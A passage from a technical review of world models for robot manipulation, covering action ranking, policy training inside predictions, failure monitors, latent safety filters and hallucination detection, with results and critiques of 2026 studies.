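Exploitation of model errors also weakens a safety filter that uses the same world model as the planner. The planner selects actions because the model predicts good outcomes for them. If a prediction is wrong, the filter is likely to rely on the same error and approve the action.

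### Ranking a few proposals from a policy

A policy trained on demonstrations mostly proposes sensible movements, so the world model can compare a handful of them instead of thousands of random ones. In AgiBot's *tau 0 wm*, one part of the system proposes several action chunks, and a video simulator predicts the result and task progress of each. The robot carries out the chunk with the highest predicted progress.

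Jain, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer*, tested ranking proposed action chunks on a real arm controlled by the VLA π0.5. At each decision, their world model, WEAVER, predicts the latent states that would follow from each of four proposed chunks, and a small network scores those states without generating images. Averaged over five tasks, including stacking bowls and pouring coffee beans, ranking raised the success rate by 14%. The gain was larger on tasks where π0.5 alone succeeded less often.

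Speed was essential to this result. On an H100 chip, WEAVER generates ten seconds of video from two cameras in 4.8 seconds, compared with 14.7 seconds for Ctrl-World with the same number of passes. But the system can predict only one chunk ahead, so it cannot rule out a grasp that will cause trouble later in the task.

Tests of ranking can easily overstate its benefit. Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, repeatedly returned a simulator to the same state and tried 16 proposals from one policy. Picking whichever proposal succeeded appeared to raise the success rate from 46% to 58%, but most of that gain was luck. If 16 identical plans each succeed half the time, at least one will almost certainly succeed, yet choosing that plan again brings no advantage. Gao and colleagues repeated each trial with fresh randomness and found that a selector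 given three outcomes per proposal would keep only 9% of the gain.

The proposals were too similar for ranking to matter, with gripper positions typically differing by less than 4 millimetres after 16 steps. The researchers therefore created more distinct alternatives by shifting the policy's plan several centimetres in different directions. Their final selector keeps the original plan unless it predicts that the plan will fail, in which case it ranks twelve shifted versions. This makes it less likely to replace a good plan with an overrated one. In simulation, the selector raised success from 76.9% to 81.6% on familiar tasks and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks absent from its training.

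### Training a policy inside the predictions

Developers can also do the slow computation before the robot starts. The policy receives a real image and proposes a chunk of actions, and the world model predicts the images that would follow. The policy then proposes its next chunk from the last predicted image, and the loop repeats. *Can World and Action Modeling Benefit Each Other under Unified Causal Training?* (2026) shows such loops running for 16 rounds of 32 actions, with only the starting images taken from a simulator. To train the policy, developers use a neural network to score the predicted runs, then adjust the policy to make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

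Jain and colleagues used WEAVER this way to produce 1,000 short segments of practice per task, keeping only those with high predicted scores. Training on real and predicted segments together worked best, with an average success rate 11% higher than training on real segments alone. Training on predicted segments alone came within 4% of training on real ones. Jain and colleagues report a 38% improvement over the original π0.5 "without any real-world interaction", but they had first adapted WEAVER to the five tasks with 50 real runs of each.

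Training a policy inside a world model's predictions can also lead it to exploit the model's errors, because training searches for behaviour that scores well. If the model shows missed grasps as successes, the policy can learn to miss. Wang and colleagues warn that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank finished policies but still unsafe for improving them. A policy trained this way keeps the behaviour it learned from the model's mistakes when it runs on the real robot, where there are no longer any predictions to reveal those mistakes.

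### World action models

*From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) defines a world action model as a policy that, while running, couples its choice of actions to a prediction of future observations. Cosmos Policy, for example, is a 2-billion-parameter network adapted from a video generator. It produces a sequence of actions, a prediction of the resulting scene and an estimate of how good that scene is. Researchers also use the term more loosely, including for systems that predict the future only during training.

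Researchers hope that a network that has learned how objects move will also choose better actions, and there is evidence for this. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) trained the same network with and without the task of predicting future features. Adding this task raised the success rate from 73.6% to 76.2% on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that vary conditions such as lighting, camera angle and object layout.

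A robot takes longer to choose actions if it keeps running the prediction during operation. In *DINO-WAM* (2026), two versions that process future features while choosing actions took 188 and 195 milliseconds, too long for ten decisions a second. Versions that learned to predict in training but skipped the prediction during operation performed about as well. *DINO-WAM* concludes that much of the benefit comes from what the network learns in training.

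### Removing the world model after training

ActEffect, from a Chinese robotics company and a Tsinghua University group, uses its world model only in training. 金 (2026) explains the method in *这个世界模型训练完就“退场”，机器人反而更能干了*, a report for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. The policy makes a quick proposal, a coarse one and a refined one for the same situation. The world model predicts the result of each, and training compares all three predictions with what happened in the recording. Training pushes the policy to make the coarse proposal's predicted result closer to the recorded one than the quick proposal's, and the refined proposal's closer still. The developers then remove the world model, so the robot spends no time or computing power on predictions.

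ActEffect succeeded in 98.8% of runs on LIBERO, the standard version of the tabletop benchmark, compared with 97.0% without the world model's feedback. The 98.8% is weak evidence of how it ranks, because *LoopedWAM* (2026) lists several systems between 98.5% and 98.7%. On LIBERO-Plus, the shifted version, ActEffect scored 80.3%, while *ChangeWAM* (2026) reports 93.9% for another system. All of ActEffect's results as of September 2026 came from simulation. The company's robot had worked for 21.5 hours without an error at a car-industry exhibition, but that was not a test of the new method.

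A robot without a world model also can't rank its proposed actions by their predicted results, as Gao and colleagues did, or use new observations to correct its predictions. *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) used such corrections to raise the success rate of an existing world action model from 77.1% to 81.4% without retraining it. Without a world model, the supervisor also has no predictions to compare with sensor readings. Developers could give the supervisor its own world model, but that would bring back some of the computation. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that real-world evidence for policies that skip prediction during operation is still limited.

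### Models that attach the wrong consequence to an action

A world model must correctly predict the result of each action, whether a robot uses the model to rank actions or to learn inside it. The model may show the arm moving as commanded but the object responding as if to a different action. For example, the predicted arm might stop short of a mug while the predicted mug moves as if pushed.

*A Case of Mistaken Identity* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test and a repair for this error. The test starts five actions from the same simulated moment: one from a demonstration, and four altered versions that hold the arm still, reverse the gripper command, reverse the direction of movement or halve the movement. For each altered action, the researchers check whether the predicted change resembles the true result of that action more than the results of the other actions. Prophet,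 a world model that developers use to train policies, passed this check in only 55% of cases on held-out data, although its predicted changes were about the right size.

The repair adds parameters, 0.06% of the model's total, to the layers that feed actions into the network. Zhou and colleagues trained them on the differences between the results of the five actions, which took less than two hours on one graphics chip. Prophet generates video by removing noise in six passes. The early passes determine what happens and the later ones mostly fill in how it looks, so the repair runs only in the first four. Running it in all six made the images less realistic. With the repair, Prophet passed the check in 71% of cases.

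The repair also improved decisions. In one simulated test, a policy succeeded in 61.9% of runs on its own and in 60.7% when the original Prophet chose among four of the policy's proposals. The repaired model raised the success rate to 67.8%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 73.6%. Across four such tests, success rates were 3 to 7 percentage points higher with the repaired model than with the original.

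The real-robot experiment tested policy training rather than planning. Zhou and colleagues trained one policy inside the original model and another inside the repaired one, with all other settings the same. Each policy then had 50 real trials in each of four scenes, with the same object positions for both. The operator did not know which policy was running. Overall success rose from 92 of 200 trials (46.0%) to 153 (76.5%). The largest gain was in a two-step task with a cup and a banana, from 14% to 62%, and the smallest was in placing a pot on a stove, from 70% to 86%.

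This is strong evidence that a world model that predicts the wrong consequences of actions can harm the policies trained inside it. But the experiment used only one type of arm. It also didn't include a policy trained without a world model, so it doesn't show how much training inside Prophet helps overall. The check needs a simulator that can return to the same moment and try all five actions, because a robot at work sees only the result of the action it took.

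## Using a world model to supervise the robot

A supervisor with a world model can check whether the robot's last action had the expected result and predict the result of the next action before the robot moves. Monitors use these predictions to raise alarms. Latent safety filters use them to determine whether the robot could still avoid a failure after a proposed action, and replace the action if not.

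### Alarms when the world model is uncertain

A world model trained only on normal work tends to be uncertain about anything else, so its uncertainty can serve as an alarm. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* on a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. The main failure was a dropped cable. A technician more than 7,000 miles away steered the robot, so the recordings show human mistakes rather than those of a learned policy.

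The model predicts the next latent state from recent gripper-camera images, joint readings and motor commands. For each number in that state, it gives a mean and a standard deviation, and the monitor's score is the average of the standard deviations. Training on 83 normal runs made the standard deviations small for familiar sequences. The images pass through an encoder that NVIDIA had already trained, which left fewer than 600,000 parameters to train.

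The monitor flagged 95.1% of failed runs and 12.1% of normal ones, averaged over 32 random choices of calibration runs. But the test set held only nine failed runs and seven normal ones. Even if the monitor had caught all nine failures, its true detection rate could be as low as 72%, because a monitor with that rate would catch all nine about 5% of the time. Each threshold also came from just seven calibration runs, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 8.

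In one failed run, the uncertainty score rose during three abandoned attempts to grab a cable, which were rare in the training data but were not failures. It rose much faster when the robot began pulling at a cable that was already plugged in, shortly before the cable fell. The score returned to normal once the cable was out of view, although the task had failed. A supervisor that uses this signal therefore has to keep a record of an alarm after the score drops. The example suggests that the monitor can warn before a failure, but Ward and colleagues did not measure warning times across the failures. They also caution that harmless changes, such as a new background colour, may set off the alarm.

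### Alarms when the result does not fit the action

A world model's uncertainty depends only on its predictions, whereas FoMo-FD, a monitor for surgical robots, scores what actually happens. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained FoMo-FD's world model only on successful demonstrations, with 225 for each simulated task and 90 for each real one.

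The model learns to gradually turn random noise into the latent state that a successful run would reach after the next four actions. To score a real result, the monitor runs this process backwards, from the observed latent state to the noise that would have produced it. The recovered numbers look like ordinary noise if the result fits the earlier images and the actions, but some are far too large if it doesn't. The score is the sum of the squares of all the recovered numbers.

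The tests covered four tasks, including picking up a needle in simulation and pulling back synthetic tissue with a real robot. For each task, the researchers set the threshold at the highest score from 19 successful runs, the smallest number that allows a 5% limit on false alarms. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor caught 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and flagged 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%). With a fixed camera, it caught only 46.2% of failures. It caught 18 of 20 insecure needle grasps with the wrist camera but none with the fixed one. The wrist camera's closer view of the instrument touching the object cannot fully explain this difference, because a version of the monitor that ignored the robot's actions caught 14 of the 20 with the fixed camera.

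Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the failures on purpose, for example by forcing the gripper open. The wrist-camera monitor caught 98.7% of these. It caught 87.8% of the 90 failures that the policy produced on its own, which is the better guide to performance in use.

Alarms came on average 0.98 seconds after the failure began. The delay was under a tenth of a second when the robot lost its grip on the tissue, but 3.4 seconds when a needle started in an unfamiliar position. An arm moving at 10 centimetres a second covers almost 10 centimetres in 0.98 seconds, more than the gap between a mug and the vase beside it, so the alarm will often come too late to stop the arm from hitting the vase. Such a monitor can still limit the damage and prevent further mistakes.

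The same world model did much worse with other scores. Using the wrist camera, prediction error, the distance between the predicted and observed latent states, caught 19.7% of failures. One likely reason is that a task can succeed in several ways, and this score penalizes all but the predicted one. An uncertainty score adapted from Ward and colleagues caught only 4.1%. They had found that uncertainty did better than prediction error, at 95.1% against 87.5%, but with nine failed runs that gap is less than one run. The two models also estimate uncertainty differently. These results suggest that an uncertainty score that works well on one robot may not work well on another.

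### Alarms before the action starts

A monitor can warn earlier if it scores the predicted result of an action before the robot takes it. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds on V-JEPA 2-AC, the feature-predicting world model that Meta used for planning. It keeps that model's image encoder and trains a new predictor on runs of the monitored robot. Before each chunk of actions, the predictor computes the features that should follow, and a small transformer turns the sequence of predictions so far into a failure score between 0 and 1.

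The monitor needs the whole sequence because the same scene can mean different things at different points in a task. A mug standing on the table is normal before a grasp, but if it is still there after the arm has lifted, the grasp missed. When Zhang and colleagues scored each prediction separately, the monitor did little better than guessing on real robots.

Foresight is trained on both successful and failed runs, and the only label each run needs is whether it succeeded. Its balanced accuracy was 94% on simulated tasks of about 250 steps, 80% at about 1,500 steps and 78% at about 8,600. The best competing monitor reached 88%, 77% and 64%, so Foresight's advantage was largest on the longest tasks. These figures are somewhat too high for every monitor, because Zhang and colleagues chose the calibration setting that gave each one its highest balanced accuracy. By AUROC, which doesn't depend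 on a threshold, Foresight's lead on the longest tasks was smaller (0.76 versus 0.72), and the earlier classifier SAFE was slightly ahead on the shortest tasks.

Because Foresight does not use a policy's activations, it can in principle supervise a policy it was not trained on. After training on runs of the VLA π0.5, it distinguished a simpler policy's failures from its successes with an AUROC of 0.94. In the reverse direction, the AUROC was only 0.56. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object and returns for it later, while the simpler policy fails after a miss. A monitor trained without examples of recovery may classify one as a failure.

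Each check takes 184 milliseconds on an H200, a data-centre chip. That is fast enough for an arm checked once per chunk of actions but slow for a warehouse robot, as RoboMonitor's checks are. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how long before a failure the alarms came.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, October 2026) did measure this. Its monitor has two parts. A detector turns the current camera images into a short list of numbers, which a scoring network converts into a risk score. A predictor estimates what that list will be after the robot's next few actions, and the same network scores the estimate. Either part can raise the alarm. If the arm is still well clear of the vase but its next few actions would knock the vase over, only the predictor could catch this in time.

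The training labels again record only whether a run succeeded or failed, but ReAP turns them into a target risk for every moment. The target stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. When Liu and colleagues instead set the target to 1 throughout failed runs, the detector's average alarm came 95% of the way through the run rather than 45%, with missed failures counted as alarms at the very end.

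The researchers tested ReAP in four simulated settings. In two of them, which used the policies OpenVLA and π0, they counted how often each part raised the alarm in 150 runs per policy. They calibrated each part to allow a false-alarm rate of 15%.

| Which part raised an alarm | OpenVLA, 75 failed runs | OpenVLA, 75 successful runs | π0, 60 failed runs | π0, 90 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
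| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |
| Predictor only | 17 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Detector only | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Neither | 13 | 54 | 9 | 87 |

With OpenVLA, ReAP caught 62 of 75 failures (83%) but flagged 21 of 75 successful runs (28%). With π0, it caught 51 of 60 failures (85%) and flagged only 3 of 90 successful runs (3%). The predictor caught 17 OpenVLA failures that the detector missed, but only four such failures with π0. The detector alone did better than the predictor alone with π0.

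On average, the alarms came before the failure by 8.1% of the run's length with OpenVLA and 4.5% with π0. In a failed run of 535 steps, that is about 43 and 24 steps. These averages exclude missed failures, and they are approximate because a vision-language model estimated when each failure began.

The leads are also longer than the prediction horizon, which is one step for OpenVLA and ten for π0. Some of the warning must therefore come from early signs of trouble. Some may also be luck, since a monitor that often raises false alarms will raise some early in runs that later fail. One older method in the comparison had an average lead of 12%, but it flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones.

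There is good evidence that the predictor uses the proposed actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with actions from another run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. The predictor is also fast, adding about 14 milliseconds to the 67 milliseconds that the policy π0.5 needs to choose its actions.

On a real two-armed robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes. The system recorded its alarms but did not stop the robot, so the experiment does not show how many failures a timely stop would have prevented.

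### Latent safety filters

Unlike an alarm, a latent safety filter also provides an action to replace an unsafe one. It applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which some filters use for systems with known physics, to a world model's latent states.

The developers first label recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(*z*) that gives a positive margin for a safe latent state *z* and a negative one for a failure. The safety value then follows the same equation as with known physics,

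*V*(*z*) = min{ℓ(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)},

where the maximum is over all actions the robot could take and *z*′ is the latent state that the world model predicts after each one. The value is again the worst margin on the safest path.

Suppose the policy proposes to swing a mug past the vase. The world model predicts the latent state after this action, and the margins along the safest path from there are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. The calculation runs backwards from the last state, which has a value of 0.4. The state before it has a value of min(0.1, 0.4) = 0.1, and the two earlier states also have a value of 0.1. If the threshold is 0.15, the filter rejects the action and switches to the fallback. A value of 0.1 is positive, so the model predicts no collision, but the mug would pass too close to the vase to leave room for error. A filter that used the average margin, 0.35, would have accepted the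 action.

A latent state has too many numbers for a grid, so developers train a neural network to approximate *V* by trying actions in the world model's rollouts. In practice they use a slightly different equation,

*V*(*z*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*z*) + γ min{ℓ(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)},

with γ just below 1. The small extra weight on the current margin helps the training settle on one answer. The same training produces the fallback, a policy that picks the action with the highest predicted safety value.

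Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used this method to extend safety filters to hazards such as spilling, for which engineers have no convenient equation. If the arm carries an open bag of flour, people mark the images in which flour has spilled instead of modeling how the bag sags, and the world model learns which movements lead to such images. It can learn this only from recordings that contain spills or near misses.

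### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

A filter built this way relies on the world model's predictions even when they are wrong. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must stay out of a forbidden region. The training data contained no drives into that region, and when the world model's rollout entered it, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on this hallucination will classify the region as safe to enter.

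The UNISafe filter treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Alongside the world model, it has an ensemble of several networks trained on the same data to predict the next latent state. Each network gives a mean and a spread. If all of them predict that a block could fall to either side, the outcome is random but the situation is familiar. If one predicts left and another predicts right, the training data was not enough to determine the prediction. UNISafe measures only this second kind of uncertainty, *u*, by taking the entropy of the networks' combined prediction and subtracting the average entropy of their separate predictions.

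The filter then replaces the margin ℓ(*z*) with min{ℓ(*z*), κ(ε − *u*)}, where ε is a threshold set by conformal calibration and κ is a scaling factor. If ℓ(*z*) is 0.5, ε is 1, *u* is 1.2 and κ is 1, the new margin is −0.2, so the state counts as a failure even though the classifier labels it safe. The safety value uses the new margin throughout, so the filter also avoids states from which the robot could not return to familiar ones.

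Seo and colleagues measure disagreement about the step from one state to the next rather than how unusual the predicted state looks, because a hallucinated state often looks normal. In the car test, their filter classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 94%, compared with 77% when they judged familiarity from the predicted state alone. Raising the threshold ε by 0.3 cut the accuracy to 71%, and lowering it by 0.3 cut it to 90%.

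In a harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the stack. Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with each filter, including their own version of the 2025 method, called LatentSafe.

| Filter | Completed safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
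| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting random variation as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate but intervened about five times as often as LatentSafe. Without UNISafe's separation of ignorance from randomness (last row), the filter prevented only a few more failures, and the robot ran out of time in more than a quarter of the trials.

Seo and colleagues also trained UNISafe for a real arm playing Jenga, using 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. They replayed 50 sequences of actions that had made the tower collapse, and fewer replays failed with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. The 20% failure rate in the block task is still far too high for a robot near people. The calibration also guarantees only that the filter will seldom mistake familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, not that the predictions for familiar transitions are right.

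### What no latent filter can tell apart

A latent filter bases its decision on the latent state and the proposed action. If the encoder maps two different situations to the same latent state, the filter must make the same decision about a given action in both, even if the world model predicts every latent state correctly.

Suppose the encoder leaves out the clear glass vase, so that a shelf with the vase and an empty shelf produce the same latent state. The filter must then treat a movement through the vase's position the same way in both cases. If it blocks the movement, the robot stops needlessly when the shelf is empty. If it allows the movement, the robot breaks the vase when it is there. A better classifier or a more accurate safety value does not help, because its input is the same in both cases. A second encoder might help if the vase is visible in the image. If the arm hides the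 vase from the camera, no encoder can recover it from that image.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026), Mootz, Amani and Akhavian proposed measuring a filter's conservatism by the overlap between safe and unsafe movements. Real images almost never produce exactly the same latent state twice, so they group recorded movements into cells with similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe movements whose cell also contains at least one unsafe movement.

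An invented example with 100 safe and 20 unsafe movements shows what the overlap implies.

| Cell | Safe movements | Unsafe movements |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 25 | 3 |
| C | 20 | 0 |
| D | 15 | 17 |

Cells B and D contain unsafe movements, so the overlap is (25 + 15)/100, or 40%. Any filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the 20 unsafe movements must refuse all of B, which contains three of them, and all of D, which contains the other 17. It therefore refuses at least 40 safe movements. It need not refuse more, because A and C contain no unsafe movements. The overlap is thus the smallest share of safe movements that such a filter can refuse. The same argument works for any number of cells and any counts.

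The overlap counts 25 safe movements in cell B because the cell also contains three unsafe ones, and it would count the same 25 if there were only one. Smaller cells usually lower the overlap, so encoders can be compared fairly only with the same number of cells and the same data. A trained classifier can separate safe from unsafe movements within a cell, so a real filter may refuse far fewer safe movements than the overlap suggests.

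### Three places to use the safety labels

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing designs in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball to a goal, and a randomly placed block is visible only in the camera images. The filter checks each action, which is a series of five pushes, and makes the ball brake if it rejects the action. An action counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

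The simplest design adds a classifier to a world model trained without safety labels. The second trains the world model on the labels along with its usual task. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate, smaller encoder on the labels only. All three designs used the same planner, and the researchers calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the hazard | Reachable goals reached |
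|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the unchanged world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The filter with the separate encoder rejected the fewest safe actions, about half as many as the others, and the planner reached as many goals with it as with no filter. Without a filter, 48% of all runs ended with the ball touching a wall or the block, compared with 7% with this filter. The other two filters allowed fewer contacts, 4% and 1%, but largely because they stopped the ball before it had gone far in most runs.

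A further test shows that the unchanged world model had lost safety-relevant information about the block's position. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the unchanged world model gave the same answer for both scenes in all 600 pairs. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of pairs. Adding the labels to the world model's own training achieved this in only 10% of pairs, perhaps because that model was still trained mostly to predict the next latent state.

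The filter that ignored the block still met its 2% limit. Most unsafe actions involved walls, and it rejected enough of those to offset accepting 15% of the ones that involved the block. A developer who checks only the overall rate would not notice that the filter ignores one type of obstacle.

The ranking comes from one simulated maze and one world model, so it may change in other settings. It also depends on how well each classifier learned. A classifier that received the exact position of the ball and the block had all the information it needed, yet it refused 26% of safe actions, more than the one with the separate encoder. The 2% limit was calibrated on random pushes, while the planner chooses its pushes to reach a goal. Its actions are not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the guarantee does not cover the runs the planner controlled.

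## Checking a world model's accuracy during operation

A latent safety filter depends on its world model's predictions, which a supervisor can check in two ways while the robot works. The supervisor can look for warning signs inside the world model, such as disagreement among several predictors. These signs are available before the robot acts, but they measure how familiar or consistent a prediction is, not whether it is right. The supervisor can also measure the prediction error by comparing the prediction with the next sensor reading, but only after the robot has acted.

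An internal signal could stop an arm before it swings a mug past a vase, whereas prediction error can reveal that the mug is slipping only after it has slipped a little. Internal signals would therefore be the better choice if they reliably rose whenever the predictions were wrong.

### Three kinds of hallucination, three warning signals

The most encouraging evidence for internal signals comes from *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026). Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model, similar in design to Dreamer 4, on simulated tasks ranging from moving objects with an arm to arcade games. Their dataset contains 427 hours of video from 210 tasks, with the action recorded at every step. They kept ten of the tasks out of the main training.

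Hansen and Wang distinguish three kinds of hallucination:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder misrepresent the scene before the model predicts anything. Given a new maze, the model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In action-marginalized hallucination, the model ignores the action. The predicted future looks plausible but is nearly the same whatever the robot does.
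- In scene-diverging hallucination, a rollout reaches an event that could not happen, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They also propose three warning signals, where *ẑ* is the predicted next latent state:

- The round-trip error is *u*_r = ‖*ẑ* − Encode(Decode(*ẑ*))‖. The software turns the predicted latent state into an image and encodes that image again. If the prediction is unlike anything the encoder and decoder learned to represent, the result differs from the original.
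- The flow instability is *u*_f = the average of ‖*x̂*(*k* + 1) − *x̂*(*k*)‖. The model makes each prediction by removing noise in several passes, and *x̂*(*k*) is its estimate of the final result at pass *k*. The average covers the second half of the passes, when a sound prediction should have settled.
- The seed variance is *u*_s = the variance of *ẑ* over *N* predictions that start from different random noise but use the same past and the same action.

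All three signals also rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by *m*, the typical change in the latent state from one step to the next. A round-trip error of 0.3 becomes 3 in a quiet scene where *m* is 0.1, and 0.5 in a busy one where *m* is 0.6. The signals need no labels or extra training, although the seed variance requires several complete predictions for each action.

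On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with how bad the rollout was. A correlation of 1 would mean the signal ranked the sequences in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean it was uninformative.

Part of this success may come from how Hansen and Wang define failure. They count a rollout as divergent if it is no closer to the real video than a repeat of the last real frame. The three signals detected divergent rollouts with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, but the amount of motion in the scene, *m*, scored 0.93 without any information about the prediction. This is probably because repeating the last frame is hard to beat in a nearly still scene, and dividing by a small *m* also makes the signals large there. The signals outperformed motion more clearly at detecting ignored actions, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 compared with 0.80. Hansen and Wang aggregated these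 scores by task, so the scores indicate which tasks the model handles badly more than when it goes wrong during a run.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is mainly due to gaps in data coverage, where the training data are thin. Two results support this. When the model reconstructed images from the ten held-out tasks, its squared pixel error was more than 100 times that on familiar tasks. Giving every task equal weight in training also lowered all three signals and made rollouts more accurate. But the number of training frames for a task predicted hallucination little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for divergent scenes. Coverage must therefore mean having data on the particular situation, not just a lot of data on the task. All the tests were in simulation, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings apply to larger models or to real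 robots with noisy sensors.

### Video models that state their confidence

A developer can also train a world model to estimate its own accuracy. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a small network to a video generator. The network uses the generator's internal activations to estimate the probability that the error in each small part of the predicted image will be below a chosen limit.

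The training uses a proper scoring rule, which gives the lowest average penalty when the stated probability is the true one. An example is the Brier score, (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if that part of the image was accurate and 0 if not. If such parts are accurate in 70% of similar cases, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.30 for stating 1.

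The predicted probabilities of accuracy were fairly well calibrated. On DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, they differed from the actual share of accurate parts by 7 percentage points on average and 17 in the worst group. In one video, the generator added a nonexistent green object to the robot's gripper, and the confidence map marked that area as doubtful.

However, well-calibrated confidence estimates don't necessarily identify the errors. A network that assigned 70% confidence to every part of every image would be perfectly calibrated if 70% of the parts were accurate, but its estimates would be useless for finding the inaccurate parts. The correlation between confidence and actual error was weak, at −0.37 for the best version on one dataset and −0.15 on DROID. Variation among several generated videos had a slightly stronger correlation with error (0.42, positive because variation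 measures uncertainty), but measuring it took much more computation.

Mei and colleagues also recorded 50 runs on a real arm under unfamiliar conditions and found only a small loss of calibration. They changed the background, lighting, clutter, target object or appearance of the gripper. All of these changes are visible to the camera, and when they attached objects such as a towel to the gripper, they took care not to alter how the robot moved. The experiment therefore does not show whether confidence would fall if the scene looked normal but a mug were heavier than usual. Mei and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution.

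### Predictions that no action could produce

Another approach leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate network to detect implausible predictions. *MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast et al., 2026) takes pairs of successive latent states from real recordings and adds random noise to the second state in each pair. The network learns to output the direction and distance of the correction that would restore the real state. During operation, it receives the current latent state and the world model's prediction. If the correction is large, the predicted state probably could not follow the current one.

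MEND needs no labelled hallucinations, and each check takes about half the computation of one world-model prediction. In two simulated navigation tasks, it separated the more accurate half of the predictions from the less accurate half with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.69. It also located errors within the image well, even in rollouts where the predicted position had drifted far from the real one.

Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could produce from states that only a different action could produce. Suppose the arm pushes a mug hard towards the vase and the world model predicts that the mug will stop short. A gentler push could have led to exactly that scene, so MEND has no basis for flagging it. The researchers added a second network to check whether the predicted change fits the action, but it did no better than guessing (0.49). They suggest this is because a world model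 uses the action in every prediction, so even its wrong predictions tend to fit the action.

This gap matters for a safety filter because a wrong prediction is most dangerous when it shows a normal, safe outcome.

### Disagreement that falls while errors grow

Ensemble disagreement has another weakness in long rollouts. The recurrent world models that Berger and colleagues tested tended to drift back towards familiar latent states, and disagreement fell as they drifted.

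The researchers trained five models for each of four simulated tasks, along with ensembles of five networks that predicted the next latent state. For each model, they picked the ten states with the lowest ensemble disagreement and the ten with the highest, and ran ten 50-step rollouts from each. They used another network to convert the latent states into body positions, then compared these with the simulator's positions under the same actions.

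Even in rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed low while the position error grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, the initially large errors shrank only if the model received a new image at every step. The results were similar whether the design used continuous or discrete latent states.

Some of the fall in disagreement is expected, because a state chosen for its extreme disagreement will usually be followed by less extreme ones. But that does not explain why, in rollouts from familiar states, disagreement stayed flat while the error grew. A supervisor that accepts a rollout because its last steps show little disagreement could therefore accept its least accurate part. This is another reason to keep an alarm active after the signal drops.

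Disagreement can also fail without this drift. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested five predictors that shared an image encoder. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error for actions like those of a trained policy, but only 0.03 for random actions. In two other model families, disagreement remained informative, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42, so a developer can't assume a result for one model will hold for another.

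### Searching for the worst case within the measured error

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a latent safety filter that uses prediction error instead. At each step, it does the following:

1. Encode the newest observation as a latent state *z*(*t*) and measure the prediction error, *e*(*t*) = ‖*z*(*t*) − *ẑ*(*t*)‖, where *ẑ*(*t*) is what the world model predicted one step earlier.
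2. Add *e*(*t*) to the list of past errors and use the list to set a radius *q*.
3. Predict the next latent state, *ẑ*(*t* + 1), for the action that the policy proposes.
4. Search all latent states within *q* of this prediction for the one with the lowest safety value.
5. If that value is at or below a threshold, replace the action with the fallback.

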